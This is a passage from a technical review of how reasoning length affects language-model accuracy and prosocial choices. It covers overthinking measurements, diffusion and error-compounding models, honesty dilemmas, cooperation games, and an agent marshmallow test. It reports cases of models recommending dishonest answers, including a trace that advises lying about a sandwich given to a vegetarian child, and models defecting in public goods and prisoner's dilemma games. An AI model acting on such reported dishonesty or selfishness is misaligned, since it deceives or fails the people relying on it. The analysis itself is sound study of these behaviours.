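The largest recent measurement is from Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They had six models write 16 traces for each of 963 questions, cut each trace at intervals of about 256 tokens, and sampled 16 answers from each cut. The best stopping point is the earliest cut with the highest share of correct answers. They count any tokens after it as redundant, and measure accuracy loss as the drop from that share to the share at the end of the trace.

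By this measure, 41.1% to 74.4% of a model's reasoning was redundant, depending on the model, and the average accuracy loss was 5.6 to 13.4 points. The averages over all six models differ considerably by question type.

| Questions | Tokens after the best point | Accuracy lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| Graduate-level science | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
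| Programming | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

MATH-500 has the largest share of redundant tokens, but the extra reasoning harms accuracy least there. A developer could cut most of the tokens and gain almost no accuracy, so a large redundant share doesn't mean that long reasoning is making the answers worse.

The accuracy losses are too high because Guan and colleagues chose the best point using the same answers they used to score it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right at each of 20 cuts, so stopping early neither helps nor harms. With 16 answers per cut, some cuts will look better than others by chance. The highest of the 20 accuracies will average 73% and the accuracy at the end will average 50%, so the procedure would produce a loss of 23 points where there is none.

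Guan and colleagues' own check shows this effect. The average loss was 11.07 points with 4 answers per cut, 9.87 with 8, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with all 16. These figures lie almost on a straight line when plotted against one divided by the square root of the number of answers. Extending the line to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about 7 points, though this is a rough extrapolation. A cleaner method would choose the stopping point using 8 of the answers and score it using the other 8.

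Even without sampling noise, choosing the best stopping point afterwards requires the answer key. A model's chance of being right can rise and fall along a single trace, and its peak is usually higher than its final value. In these measurements, full traces were right 72.3% of the time. Stopping all 16 traces for each question at that question's best token limit would raise this to about 76%, and stopping each trace at its own best point would raise it to about 81%. More than half of the apparent gain therefore depends on stopping different attempts at the same question in different places.

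*Conserved Verdicts* tests how much of such a gain can be achieved. Using the correct answers to stop each trace at its best checkpoint raised accuracy by 1.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, close to Guan and colleagues' 1.8 points on MATH-500. Of 44 stopping rules that did not use the answers, none improved the smaller model's accuracy while saving tokens. On mathematics, at least, the main reason to stop early is to use fewer tokens. The larger losses on science and programming questions leave more room for improvement, but the hindsight figures don't show how much of it a usable rule would achieve.

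### Where accuracy does not fall

Gema and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on four sets of school arithmetic problems (MultiArith, ASDiv, GSM8K and GSM-IC) and found no inverse scaling. GSM-IC contains irrelevant information, so distraction alone is not enough to lower accuracy. Its distractions are easy, whereas those in the fruit-counting task look like harder mathematics than the question itself. When the researchers replaced the mathematical distractions in the counting task with remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment, accuracy never fell by more than about 2 points.

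Longer reasoning mostly left accuracy unchanged or improved it on nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Worse performance by larger models on a task therefore doesn't reliably predict how longer reasoning will affect accuracy on it.

The arithmetic results cover only a narrow range of lengths. Even when the prompt told the models to use the full budget, they wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on these problems, less than they wrote about the apple and the orange. Accuracy held up at these lengths, but it could still fall if someone forced the models to continue for another 10,000 tokens.

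## Why accuracy can fall as reasoning grows

In the simplest diffusion model of decision-making, with a constant drift towards the right answer and no initial bias, accuracy can only rise with time, so a decline needs another explanation. Researchers have proposed that later evidence favours the wrong answer, that the language model's answers become more varied, that small errors compound, or that attention weakens as the reasoning trace gets longer.

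Some reported declines occur because correct traces finish early and leave a less accurate group still running, rather than because longer reasoning makes answers worse. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* reports an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model could reason for up to 16,384 tokens. Between 4,096 tokens and that limit, accuracy among the traces still running fell by 28.6 points. The loss of finished traces, most of them correct, lowered accuracy by 36.5 points, while changes to answers within the continuing traces raised it by 7.9 points (95% interval −4.4 to 21.8). The model was not forced to continue, so those traces stopped on their own or at the limit. The declines that this effect does not explain come mostly from experiments in which the prompt misled the model or the experimenter made it continue.

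### Drift that turns against the right answer

Suppose the useful evidence runs out at time T₁, and distractions dominate after that. The drift is v₁ before T₁ and v₂ afterwards, so accuracy at a later time T is

Φ((v₁T₁ + v₂(T − T₁)) / (s√T))

With s = 1 and a drift of 0.2 for 25 steps, accuracy reaches 84%. If the drift then changes to −0.05, accuracy falls to 55% at step 100, 50% at step 125 and 25% at step 400.

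About half of the fall by step 100 comes from noise. If the drift merely dropped to zero after step 25, accuracy would still fall to 69%, because the later steps would add noise to a total that had stopped growing. Accuracy can fall even while the drift still points to the right answer, because new noise dilutes the early evidence. The fall starts as soon as the drift drops below half its earlier value. With a late drift of +0.05, for example, accuracy dips from 84% to 81% at step 75 before recovering.

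This argument assumes that the model weighs late steps as heavily as early ones. A decider that could detect when its useful evidence had run out could ignore all later steps and stay at 84% accuracy.

The best evidence that accuracy can fall as reasoning grows comes from tasks that Gema and colleagues built. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied more on weaker predictors of students' grades. But accuracy at counting fruit held up when the distractions were not mathematical, which suggests that longer reasoning is not harmful in itself.

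A distraction can also come from the model's own doubts. Dang and colleagues, as cited by Hu and colleagues, found that overthinking often began when a model's first, intuitive answer conflicted with its later reasoning. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 traces from a 4-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME. Among traces of similar length, the wrong ones contained more unproductive self-reflection, so accuracy was related to the content of a trace as well as its length. This does not show that the doubts caused the errors, because a model has more to doubt once its reasoning has gone wrong.

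A model can recover from a misleading sentence if it keeps reasoning. *Conserved Verdicts* inserted a sentence at 90 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the right answer, announcing an error and giving a wrong answer as the correct one. When the model had to reply immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time and gave the planted answer 64.4% of the time. When it continued reasoning, it finished with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the planted sentence. In the diffusion model, this looks like a large push towards the wrong answer followed by a drift back to the right one. These were mathematics problems, where the model can redo the calculation. It may not be able to recover in a comparable way from a distraction that stays in the prompt and looks relevant every time the model rereads it.

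On some problems, the model does seem to drift towards a wrong answer. The same researchers had it write eight new traces for each of 367 problems. In 100 of the 2,936 traces, it had a right answer early on and then lost it. On five problems this happened in at least five of the eight traces, though no problem would be expected to reach that number if all carried the same risk. The ten worst problems produced 40% of the losses.

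If the drift reverses, wrong answers should match one another, because the same distraction produces them. On a question with two options, accuracy should also eventually fall below 50%. The other accounts predict neither result.

### Answers that spread out

*Does Thinking More always Help?* proposes that extra reasoning makes a model's answers more varied without making them better. Imagine that answers lie on a line. The model's answers follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and the reward for an answer is a bell curve of width w, centred a distance m from the model's average answer. The expected reward is then

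exp(−m² / (2(w² + σ²))) / √(2π(w² + σ²))

If the model's answers cluster tightly around a wrong answer, some extra variance brings a few of them close to the right one, but too much spreads them so widely that few land near it. Expected reward peaks when the variance σ² equals m² − w², where m is the distance from the average answer to the right one and w is the width of the reward function. With m = 2 and w = 1, the expected reward is 0.072 at a variance of 0.25, 0.121 at the peak of 3, and 0.074 at 24. If m is smaller than w, the average answer is already close to the right one, and any extra variance lowers the expected reward.

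The experiment behind this proposal used budget forcing on three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 82.2% of the time at its natural length of 385 tokens. Adding "Wait"s raised its accuracy to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, but accuracy fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. On both GSM8K and MATH-500, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety, rose with length. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell below its original level. The paper concludes that the early gains are largely an illusion produced by randomness rather than better reasoning.

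The paper's own comparison with voting casts doubt on that conclusion. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, the researchers had the same model write many separate traces for each GSM8K question and took the most common answer, which was right about 92% of the time. On those questions, the model's most common answer was already right at its natural length, so spreading its answers out could only lower accuracy. On the other 8%, spreading could help, but the right answer could not make up more than 50% of the answers as long as a wrong one remained more common. Spread alone could therefore have added at most about 4 points, even if it did no harm on the other questions, but accuracy rose by 5.1 points. The estimate is rough, because a vote over a limited number of traces can miss the model's most common answer, but it suggests that the first few "Wait"s led to some real corrections.

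The later decline fits the proposal better, though the entropy figures are hard to interpret. At an entropy of 3.0, the model still answered 78.3% of the MATH-500 problems correctly. If entropy measured only which answer the model gave, the remaining 21.7% would have to be spread over more than a thousand different wrong answers per problem, so the measure probably also reflects differences in how the model worded its replies. The added "Wait"s may also have caused the decline, since each one suggests that the current answer is wrong.

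In the two-option example, a drift that falls to zero has much the same effect as growing spread. The early evidence still favours the right answer, but the result of each run depends increasingly on noise, so accuracy falls towards 50% but not below it. If answers are only spreading out, a vote over many runs should still find the right one, even at lengths where a single run is unreliable.

Growing spread in a model's answers could also explain why Caldarella and colleagues saw models lose more right answers on free-form questions, which allow many more wrong answers.

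### Errors that compound

A model that divides a problem into more steps has an easier task at each step but more chances to make a mistake. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, turn this into a formula for tasks made of T operations, such as a sum with T additions. The model splits the task into N steps. At each step, it picks the wrong thing to work out next with probability T/C, where C is the size of the hardest task it has trained for. It then solves the step wrongly with probability T/(NM), where M stands for the model's ability, the number of operations it can attempt in one step. If one mistake ruins the final answer, accuracy is

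A(N) = α [(1 − T/C)(1 − T/(NM))]ᴺ

where α is a constant. With α = 1, T = M and T/C = 0.01, accuracy is 25% with 2 steps, 32% with 8 and 19% with 64.

The best number of steps is

N* = TZ / (M(Z + 1))

where Z is the solution of Z exp(Z) = −(1 − T/C)/e that lies below −1. In the example, N* is 7.7. When T is much smaller than C, N* is roughly √(TC/2)/M, so harder tasks need more steps and abler models need fewer. Doubling the model's ability halves the best number of steps to about 4 and raises accuracy there to 56%. Doubling the task's size instead raises the best number to about 11, but accuracy there is only 9%.

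The eventual decline comes entirely from the fixed risk of picking the wrong next step. Without it, accuracy in the example would keep rising towards 37%, because the risk of error in each step would shrink as fast as the number of steps grew. The formula also assumes that mistakes are never corrected. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as further ways of dividing up a task, but a check can also repair an earlier error, and the model repaired most of the planted errors. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that the error from a mistaken chain can stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially with the number of steps, depending on how stable the process is.

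Wu and colleagues' cleanest evidence comes from small GPT-2 models that they trained on addition. A control token set how many additions the model did per step, which let the experimenters choose the number of steps. On sums with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. After reinforcement learning, it shifted towards using 5 steps.

Wu and colleagues sampled 60 solutions of varied length from larger models for each of 30 hard mathematics problems. The best length for accuracy fell from 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 steps for one with 72 billion. For the smallest model, the best length rose with question difficulty (a correlation of 0.57). But Wu and colleagues measured difficulty by the error rate in the same 60 solutions they used to find the best length, so chance could affect both. *Why Does Reasoning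 Length Converge?* (2025) also found that the best length rose with difficulty in three small Qwen2.5 models. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a best length in a different way and notes that Wu and colleagues' version depends on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty.

Unlike the other accounts, this one predicts that the best reasoning length depends on the task's difficulty and the model's ability. However, it concerns how finely a model divides its work, not what happens if the model continues after reaching an answer. The closest equivalent for forced continuation is a fixed risk of losing a right answer at each added step. If that risk were 1%, only 37% of right answers would remain right after 100 more steps.

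### A related formula that does not produce a decline

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, give a different argument that reasoning has a best length. In their model, each step moves a belief part of the way towards the right answer if it addresses the right question, or away from it if it misleads. The size of the move depends on the weight given to the step, and every step also adds noise. They argue that more steps reduce bias but accumulate variance, so the expected squared error must fall and then rise.

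With a constant weight and alignment, this does not follow. If b₀ is the initial squared error, the expected squared error after N steps is

B + (b₀ − B)ρ²ᴺ, where ρ = 1 − γα and B = γ²σ² / (1 − ρ²)

When ρ lies between −1 and 1, the error moves towards B without reversing direction. With b₀ = 4, γ = α = 0.5 and σ = 1, it goes from 4 to 2.5 to 1.66 and eventually approaches 0.57. The variance levels off because each step shrinks the old noise while adding new noise.

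For the error to rise, the weight or the alignment has to change along the way. Suppose the alignment in the example switches to −0.5 after five steps, which is the same reversal of drift as before in different notation. The error has fallen to 0.76 by then, but three more steps raise it to 4.2, higher than where it began.

In the accompanying experiment, eight models had to infer hidden rules from short records of games, such as a chess variant in which a piece moved in a straight line and then one square diagonally. On one of the chess rules, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time. This result compares different models, not different lengths of reasoning. The models also differed in size, since the version of DeepSeek-R1 that Jin and colleagues ran had only 32 billion parameters,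 far fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

### Attention that fades over a long trace

The addition results point to a weakness in the compounding formula. If the steps in a 24-step solution are easier than those in a 5-step one, each should be at least as reliable. A model that is right 96% of the time with 5 steps should then be right at least 82% of the time with 24, but it was right only 68% of the time. In that experiment, steps seem to have become less reliable in longer solutions.

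Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, build their account on errors of this kind. As the trace grows, they argue, the model's attention spreads over more text and the model finds it harder to recover the current state of the problem. They write the chance of a mistake at step d as

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

where ε₀ is the basic error rate, γ is the rate at which attention decays, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still use its earlier work. Adding up the risks gives an upper limit on the chance of completing m steps without a mistake:

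exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L))

For GPT-4o, the researchers estimate ε₀ = 0.02 and γ/L = 0.001. The formula then gives an accuracy of 78% at 10 steps, 50% at 22 and 34% at 30. These figures match GPT-4o's actual accuracy because the researchers fitted the formula to it.

The main task was to rearrange a row of up to 16 elements by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Across twelve models, accuracy dropped below 50% at depths between 19 and 31. On puzzles deeper than 20, the models solved 17% to 42% by reasoning alone and 76% to 94% when they could call a program that finds the solution.

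It is hard to tell from such a curve whether the risk of error per step grows. A constant risk of 3.1% per step would also give 50% accuracy at depth 22, and its accuracy of 73% at depth 10 and 39% at depth 30 would be within about five points of the growing-risk curve. Guo and colleagues had 5,000 puzzles, enough for a statistical test to favour growing risk, but they describe the acceleration as modest. The evidence for a link to attention is weaker still. Attention did become more spread out as traces grew, but they calculate that this accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They attribute the rest to declining attention to the most important tokens, which they did not measure separately.

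Guo and colleagues also tried to test their account against rival explanations. They reasoned that if models failed because they had learned the wrong length of reasoning, training on solutions of the best length should help a lot. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 such solutions, but accuracy on the deeper puzzles rose by only 0.9 points. Asking models to reason longer added 0.6 to 1.2 points. Telling them how many swaps the solution needed added 5.7 points on average.

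This counts against the idea that models have merely learned to reason at the wrong length, but it does little to rule out compounding errors. Wu and colleagues never predicted that such training would produce a large gain on every task, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they set the thresholds for the rival account themselves. They required fine-tuning to add at least 5 points, and the gain from revealing the number of swaps meets that threshold. In the compounding formula, accuracy on a hard task can also be low at the best length, as in the example where doubling the task's size left accuracy at only 9%. A small gain from learning the right length is compatible with both accounts.

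Depth measures how hard a puzzle is, not how long the model was made to think about it, so lower accuracy at greater depth is not inverse scaling in reasoning length. Guo and colleagues also restrict their account to tasks in which the model must keep an exact state through many operations, so it does not obviously apply to counting an apple and an orange or deciding whether a request is harmful.

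If fading attention causes the errors, a model should be more likely to get the same step wrong after a long trace than after a short one. An experimenter could test this by copying the correct state of a puzzle from step 25 into a fresh prompt and asking for the next few swaps. The model should do better than when it continues the original trace if fading attention is the cause, but no better if the risk of error is the same at every step. Aghajohari and colleagues got a gain by deleting most of a model's earlier reasoning, which fits fading attention, though the deletion may also have removed old mistakes and distractions.

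### Experiments that would separate the accounts

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the shortest of several traces on the same mathematics question was right 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more often than a random one. Across all the benchmarks, the longest was right 5.4 to 18.8 points less often. Any of the four accounts could explain this, and so could an early mistake that made the model write more, so the result does not help to choose between the accounts.

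Caldarella and colleagues examined 4,842 reasoning traces that had lost a right answer and found mostly logical errors or misread images, with few calculation errors. This suggests that a build-up of arithmetic mistakes is not the main reason accuracy falls. But choosing the wrong next step would also look like a logical error, so the finding does not rule out other kinds of error compounding.

Sampling repeatedly at several imposed lengths would help distinguish a drift that turns negative from one that falls to zero. In the example where the drift becomes −0.05, a single run is right 55% of the time at step 100, and a majority vote over 101 independent runs is right about 84% of the time. By step 400, a single run is right 25% of the time and the vote is almost always wrong. If the drift had fallen to zero instead, the vote would still favour the right answer at step 400. The repeated answers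 that Guan and colleagues sampled could show whether the wrong answers agree. However, answers from the same cut share a trace, so the comparison would also need separate traces on the same question.

More than one explanation may be right, since a prompt full of irrelevant numbers and a puzzle with 30 swaps could cause different failures. The table gives each explanation's predictions, assuming that it alone is right and that accuracy has already begun to fall.

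| Account | Forced continuation | Many separate runs on one question | Distractors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift turns against the right answer | Accuracy keeps falling and can go below chance | Wrong answers agree, and voting makes accuracy worse once most runs are wrong | The decline disappears |
| Answers spread out | Accuracy falls towards chance | Wrong answers scatter, and voting still finds the right one if it was the most common at first | The decline remains |
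| Errors compound | Each added step loses about the same share of the remaining right answers | Wrong answers mostly scatter, and the best length is greater for harder questions and smaller for abler models | Accuracy may be higher, but the decline remains |
| Attention fades | Each added step loses a larger share than the one before | Wrong answers mostly scatter, and first mistakes become more frequent later in the trace | The decline remains unless the distractors took up much of the text |

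## Honesty, generosity and the pull of a default answer

The choice between keeping a raise and giving it up to credit a teammate has no answer key, because honesty conflicts with self-interest. If longer reasoning changes the answer, the change does not count as a gain or loss in accuracy. The diffusion model can still describe such a choice, with drift representing how strongly the decider prefers one option. The decider may also have a *default*, an option it favours before weighing the particular case.

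### Two seconds to be generous

Chen and Krajbich looked for defaults in people by having 102 participants make 200 choices about dividing money with an anonymous partner. In one choice, the participant could take 95 units and leave the partner 18, or take 85 and leave 21. Participants had to make 50 of the choices within 2 seconds each, and had to wait 10 seconds before making each of another 50. They took as long as they liked over the other 100.

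Participants who were generous when they had unlimited time became more generous under the 2-second limit, and selfish participants became more selfish. The 10-second wait made selfish participants less selfish. It also seemed to make generous participants slightly less generous, but that change was small enough to be due to chance.

Chen and Krajbich's simulations showed that hurrying has this effect only if the decider starts with a lean. Suppose a generous person has a drift of 0.05 towards the generous option, with s = 1 and no lean. Moving the bounds in from 10 to 5 lowers the share of generous choices from 73% to 62%. If the same person starts with a lean of 4 towards generosity, moving the bounds in raises the share from 87% to 94%. For a selfish person with the opposite drift and lean, the share falls from 13% to 6%.

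Chen and Krajbich estimated each person's starting point only from choices made without a time limit, which matters because a starting lean could otherwise be used to explain any result. People whose starting point leaned towards generosity tended to be more generous under the time limit than after the 10-second wait, with a correlation of 0.46. The lean was in the expected direction for 70 of the 102 participants. Chen and Krajbich acknowledge that their evidence about the wait is weaker, since people may have decided early and then waited for the time to pass.

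In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020) argue instead that people in a hurry look first at the payoff they care about most and run out of time to consider the other. They tracked the eyes of 60 people who had either 1.5 or 10 seconds to choose. A model of choice that assumed people start out leaning toward one option could not reliably predict how time pressure would change each person's generosity (a correlation of 0.22), while a model that used their eye movements did better (0.48).

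In a second experiment with 200 people, Teoh and colleagues controlled which payoff participants saw first. Seeing their own payoff first made people more selfish, but only under time pressure. An apparent default may therefore result from the order in which evidence arrives. A language model's reasoning trace also covers some considerations before others, and in the distilled models the opening sentence could determine whether the model refused.

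### Honesty after 1, 4, 16 and 64 sentences

Yuan and colleagues gave dilemmas like the one about the raise to six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, and told them to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences before choosing. When the models had to answer at once, the honest option was the more probable one about 80% of the time. Reasoning made honesty more likely in every family, and longer reasoning generally increased it further. (In the experiments on people that they cite, by contrast, time pressure made participants more honest.) Google's Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it reasoned, but the results were almost the same at its low, medium and high reasoning levels.

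Some of this effect comes from the request to reason. In many cases where reasoning changed the answer, the model had already switched to honesty after the instruction to deliberate, before writing anything. Comparing 1 sentence of reasoning with 64 therefore tests the effect of length better than comparing 1 with none, although asking for 64 sentences may also make the question seem more important.

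The models also favoured whichever option came last, and reasoning weakened this initial bias, as expected. This weakening alone would make a model more honest when the dishonest option came last and less honest when it came first. But honesty rose in nearly all cases with both orders, with a larger rise when the dishonest option came last, so something else was also moving the models towards honesty.

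The models may have found better arguments for honesty as they wrote. To test how much the reasoning revealed, Yuan and colleagues cut traces from the largest Gemma model just before the decision became clear, and had another model predict how each would end. The predictions were right for about 97% of the traces that ended in an honest recommendation but only 53% of those that ended in a dishonest one. In one trace, about a babysitter who had given a chicken sandwich to the child of strict vegetarians, the model set out the case for each option at length and then recommended lying.

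The raters did better than Yuan and colleagues suggest in describing the 53% as no better than chance. A rater who learned nothing from the traces and guessed "honest" 97% of the time would have identified only 3% of the dishonest ones. In signal detection terms, the raters had a d′ of about 2 and a strong bias towards predicting honesty. Given equal numbers of honest and dishonest endings, their predictions of dishonesty were right about 95% of the time. The traces therefore contain a good deal of information about the outcome, although nearly half of the dishonest ones looked honest.

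The dilemma itself also seems to matter. When reasoning changed the answer to a dilemma from dishonest to honest in at least one of two models, it did so in both 17% of the time, on average. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the effect depends more on each model's peculiarities than on the content of the dilemma. But only about a fifth of the dilemmas got dishonest answers to begin with, and two randomly chosen fifths would overlap by 11% on this measure.

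### Whether dishonest answers are less stable

Yuan and colleagues propose that dishonest answers are *metastable*, meaning that they last only until something disturbs them. On this view, each sentence of reasoning slightly changes the model's internal state, and these shifts are more likely to change a dishonest answer than an honest one. Honesty is then a stable default, and the model can return to it without finding a good argument for doing so.

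Their evidence is that dishonest answers flipped far more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled a new trace, or added random noise to the model's internal activity as it reasoned.

The result for new traces would occur even if honest and dishonest answers were equally stable. In two runs on the same dilemma, an honest answer followed by a dishonest one is as likely as the reverse, so across all dilemmas the two kinds of flip are equally common. If 80% of answers are honest, there are four times as many honest answers as dishonest ones, so each dishonest answer must be four times as likely to flip. The same applies to rewording if the original wording is just one version among many. Noise during reasoning changes what the model writes, so adding it may be little different from sampling another trace. When the model had to answer at once, noise mostly had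 no clear effect. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because the noise acted only once instead of building up over many steps.

Their analysis of individual traces avoids most of this problem. They cut traces from a small Gemma model after every sentence and recorded the answer the model would give if stopped there. They used only cases where reasoning had changed the answer, with equal numbers changing to honest and to dishonest. Runs of honest answers were still longer than runs of dishonest ones.

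They also looked for the difference in the models' hidden states. They took the states just before the answer in two traces that made the same recommendation, moved in small steps from one to the other, and checked whether the model still favoured that recommendation. Gemma-3-12B did so along every path between honest traces but only 161 of 192 paths between dishonest ones. Olmo-3-7B did so along only 146 of 294 dishonest paths. But the smallest Gemma and Qwen models kept favouring the recommendation along every path of both kinds unless the researchers added noise. Reasoning increased honesty in all of these families, so the difference between honest and dishonest paths is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

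### Drifting back to a default, in numbers

The stable-default account can be written as a model with two states. Suppose that at each sentence a model with a dishonest answer switches to the honest one with probability 0.05, and a model with an honest answer switches to the dishonest one with probability 0.01. If h₀ is the share of honest answers at the start, the share after n sentences is

h(n) = h* + (h₀ − h*) × (1 − 0.05 − 0.01)ⁿ, where h* = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01)

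At h* = 83%, switches in the two directions balance, because honest answers are five times as common and a fifth as likely to change. The starting share has less influence with every sentence, as 0.94ⁿ shrinks. The table compares this with a diffusion model that has no starting lean, a drift of 0.12 per sentence towards honesty, and s = 1.

| Sentences | Two states, 60% honest at the start | Two states, 95% honest at the start | Accumulation |
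|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 94% | 55% |
| 4 | 65% | 92% | 59% |
| 16 | 75% | 88% | 68% |
| 64 | 83% | 84% | 83% |
| 256 | 83% | 83% | 97% |

Honesty rises in both models between 1 and 64 sentences, so a rise over that range cannot tell them apart. By 256 sentences, honesty has levelled off in the two-state model but is approaching 100% in the accumulation model. The second column gives another test. Under the two-state model, longer reasoning should make the language model *less* honest on any dilemmas that start at 95% honest, even though honesty is the default. Under the accumulation model, if the drift and the starting lean are both towards honesty, honesty could fall at first but would later recover.

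If drift varied between dilemmas, average honesty would also level off, but nearly all long runs on any one dilemma would end in the same answer. In the two-state model, 17% of runs are dishonest at any late point, and each run has a 1.7% chance of changing its answer at the next sentence, no matter how long it has already reasoned.

The available evidence on that last prediction goes against constant switching rates. If the rates never changed, late stretches of honest answers would be no longer than early ones. Yuan and colleagues found that honest stretches grew longer as the trace went on, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between a stretch's length and its position. Dishonest stretches grew longer too (0.57). Both kinds of answer become more stable as reasoning continues, as accumulation and self-reinforcement predict. Honesty could still be the more stable answer, but the chance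 of switching away from either answer would have to fall as the trace went on.

A control with irrelevant text would test the account more directly. If disturbance is enough to make a model more honest, writing 64 sentences about gardening before it chooses should also do so. If honesty rises only when the sentences concern the dilemma, their content is causing the increase. Wei and colleagues used a row of dots as a similar control in arithmetic.

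### When reasoning reduces cooperation

Economic games involve a different prosocial choice. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a public goods game, the kind of cooperation game that Krajbich and colleagues used with people. Each of four players either kept 100 points or contributed them all, and every point contributed gave each player half a point. A player therefore earned more by keeping the points, but the group earned most if everyone contributed.

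GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. Most of the fall came within the first five or six steps. This test varied the reasoning length imposed on a single model, so it is more informative than a comparison of two models. However, GPT-4o also generated the steps, and in one trial the last of five was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The procedure may therefore have influenced the model's priorities as well as lengthened its reasoning.

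Li and Shirado then compared models from four companies with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in the public goods game and in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players can give up points to give the other player twice as many.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
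| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 |

Only the last row compares the same model with and without reasoning, and there cooperation barely changed. Claude did become less generous in a third game, giving away an average of 41 out of 100 points without extended thinking and 32 with it. The large drops in the other rows could reflect differences in training as well as reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 also shows that a model can be selfish without reasoning first.

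All of these models are now old, and later comparisons do not show a general decline. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. The players could join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 of its 20 tokens, while the non-reasoning models contributed 14 to 19. But within a single model, o3-mini, the average contribution rose with the effort setting, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6.

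The highest effort setting had only one run, and its average doesn't show how divided the contributions were. About 66% were 15 tokens or more and 30% were 5 or fewer, whereas at low effort hardly any were at either extreme. More effort seems to have moved individual choices away from the middle, some up and some down.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reported on a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. The reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, which was no lower than the 43% to 57% for three older non-reasoning models. The reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with partners that rewarded cooperation and 18% with partners that exploited it.

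In the final round, when a player has nothing more to gain from its partner's goodwill, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners and Claude always cooperated. Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expressions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a study of 38 games, also reports differences between companies' models and between model generations.

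de Melo and colleagues included a game in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and the reasoning models always did. Taken with the earlier results, this looks less like a default of selfishness than a drift towards whatever pays in the game. The comparison between generations cannot show that reasoning caused it, and the newer models still outperformed the older ones in this game with smaller thinking budgets. De Melo and colleagues call for tests with graded budgets on one fixed model. Nor would following the payoff explain the honesty dilemmas, where reasoning moved models towards the option that costs money.

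### Required deliberation in an agent

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, September 2026) seems at first to contradict the stable-default account. The study adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or get two by waiting. At each of 20 steps, a model could wait or eat the marshmallow, and eating it ended the episode. Eight models waited to the end in about 82% of 84,540 episodes. Half of the conditions required the model to use a tool for asking itself questions, and the other half made the tool optional.

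Requiring the tool had a real but small effect, multiplying the odds of eating at a given step by 1.10. If the risk were 1% at every step, this would raise the share of models that eat before the end from 18% to 20%. Asking the model to play a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds by 8.65, which would raise the share from 18% to 81%. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the questions draw attention to the temptation. The questions may also have helped models play their assigned roles, since some prompts told them that they craved marshmallows, and almost all the models waited without the roles.

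The experiment varied whether a model had to use a tool, not how long it reasoned. Bogdanov and colleagues report that among models that ate early, denser reasoning was associated with more self-contradiction. But they measured density as the number of words such as "because" and "but" per 100 words, which doesn't measure length either.

Even if required questioning leads to more reasoning, the result is consistent with waiting being a stable default, because eating is irreversible. If a dishonest answer in the two-state example took effect at once and could not be withdrawn, a model that began honestly and had a 1% chance of switching at each sentence would have acted dishonestly in 47% of runs after 64 sentences. A stable default protects an agent that can act at any moment much less than it protects a model that reasons first and answers once, because each extra step gives the agent another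 chance to do something it cannot undo.

### Naming the default in advance

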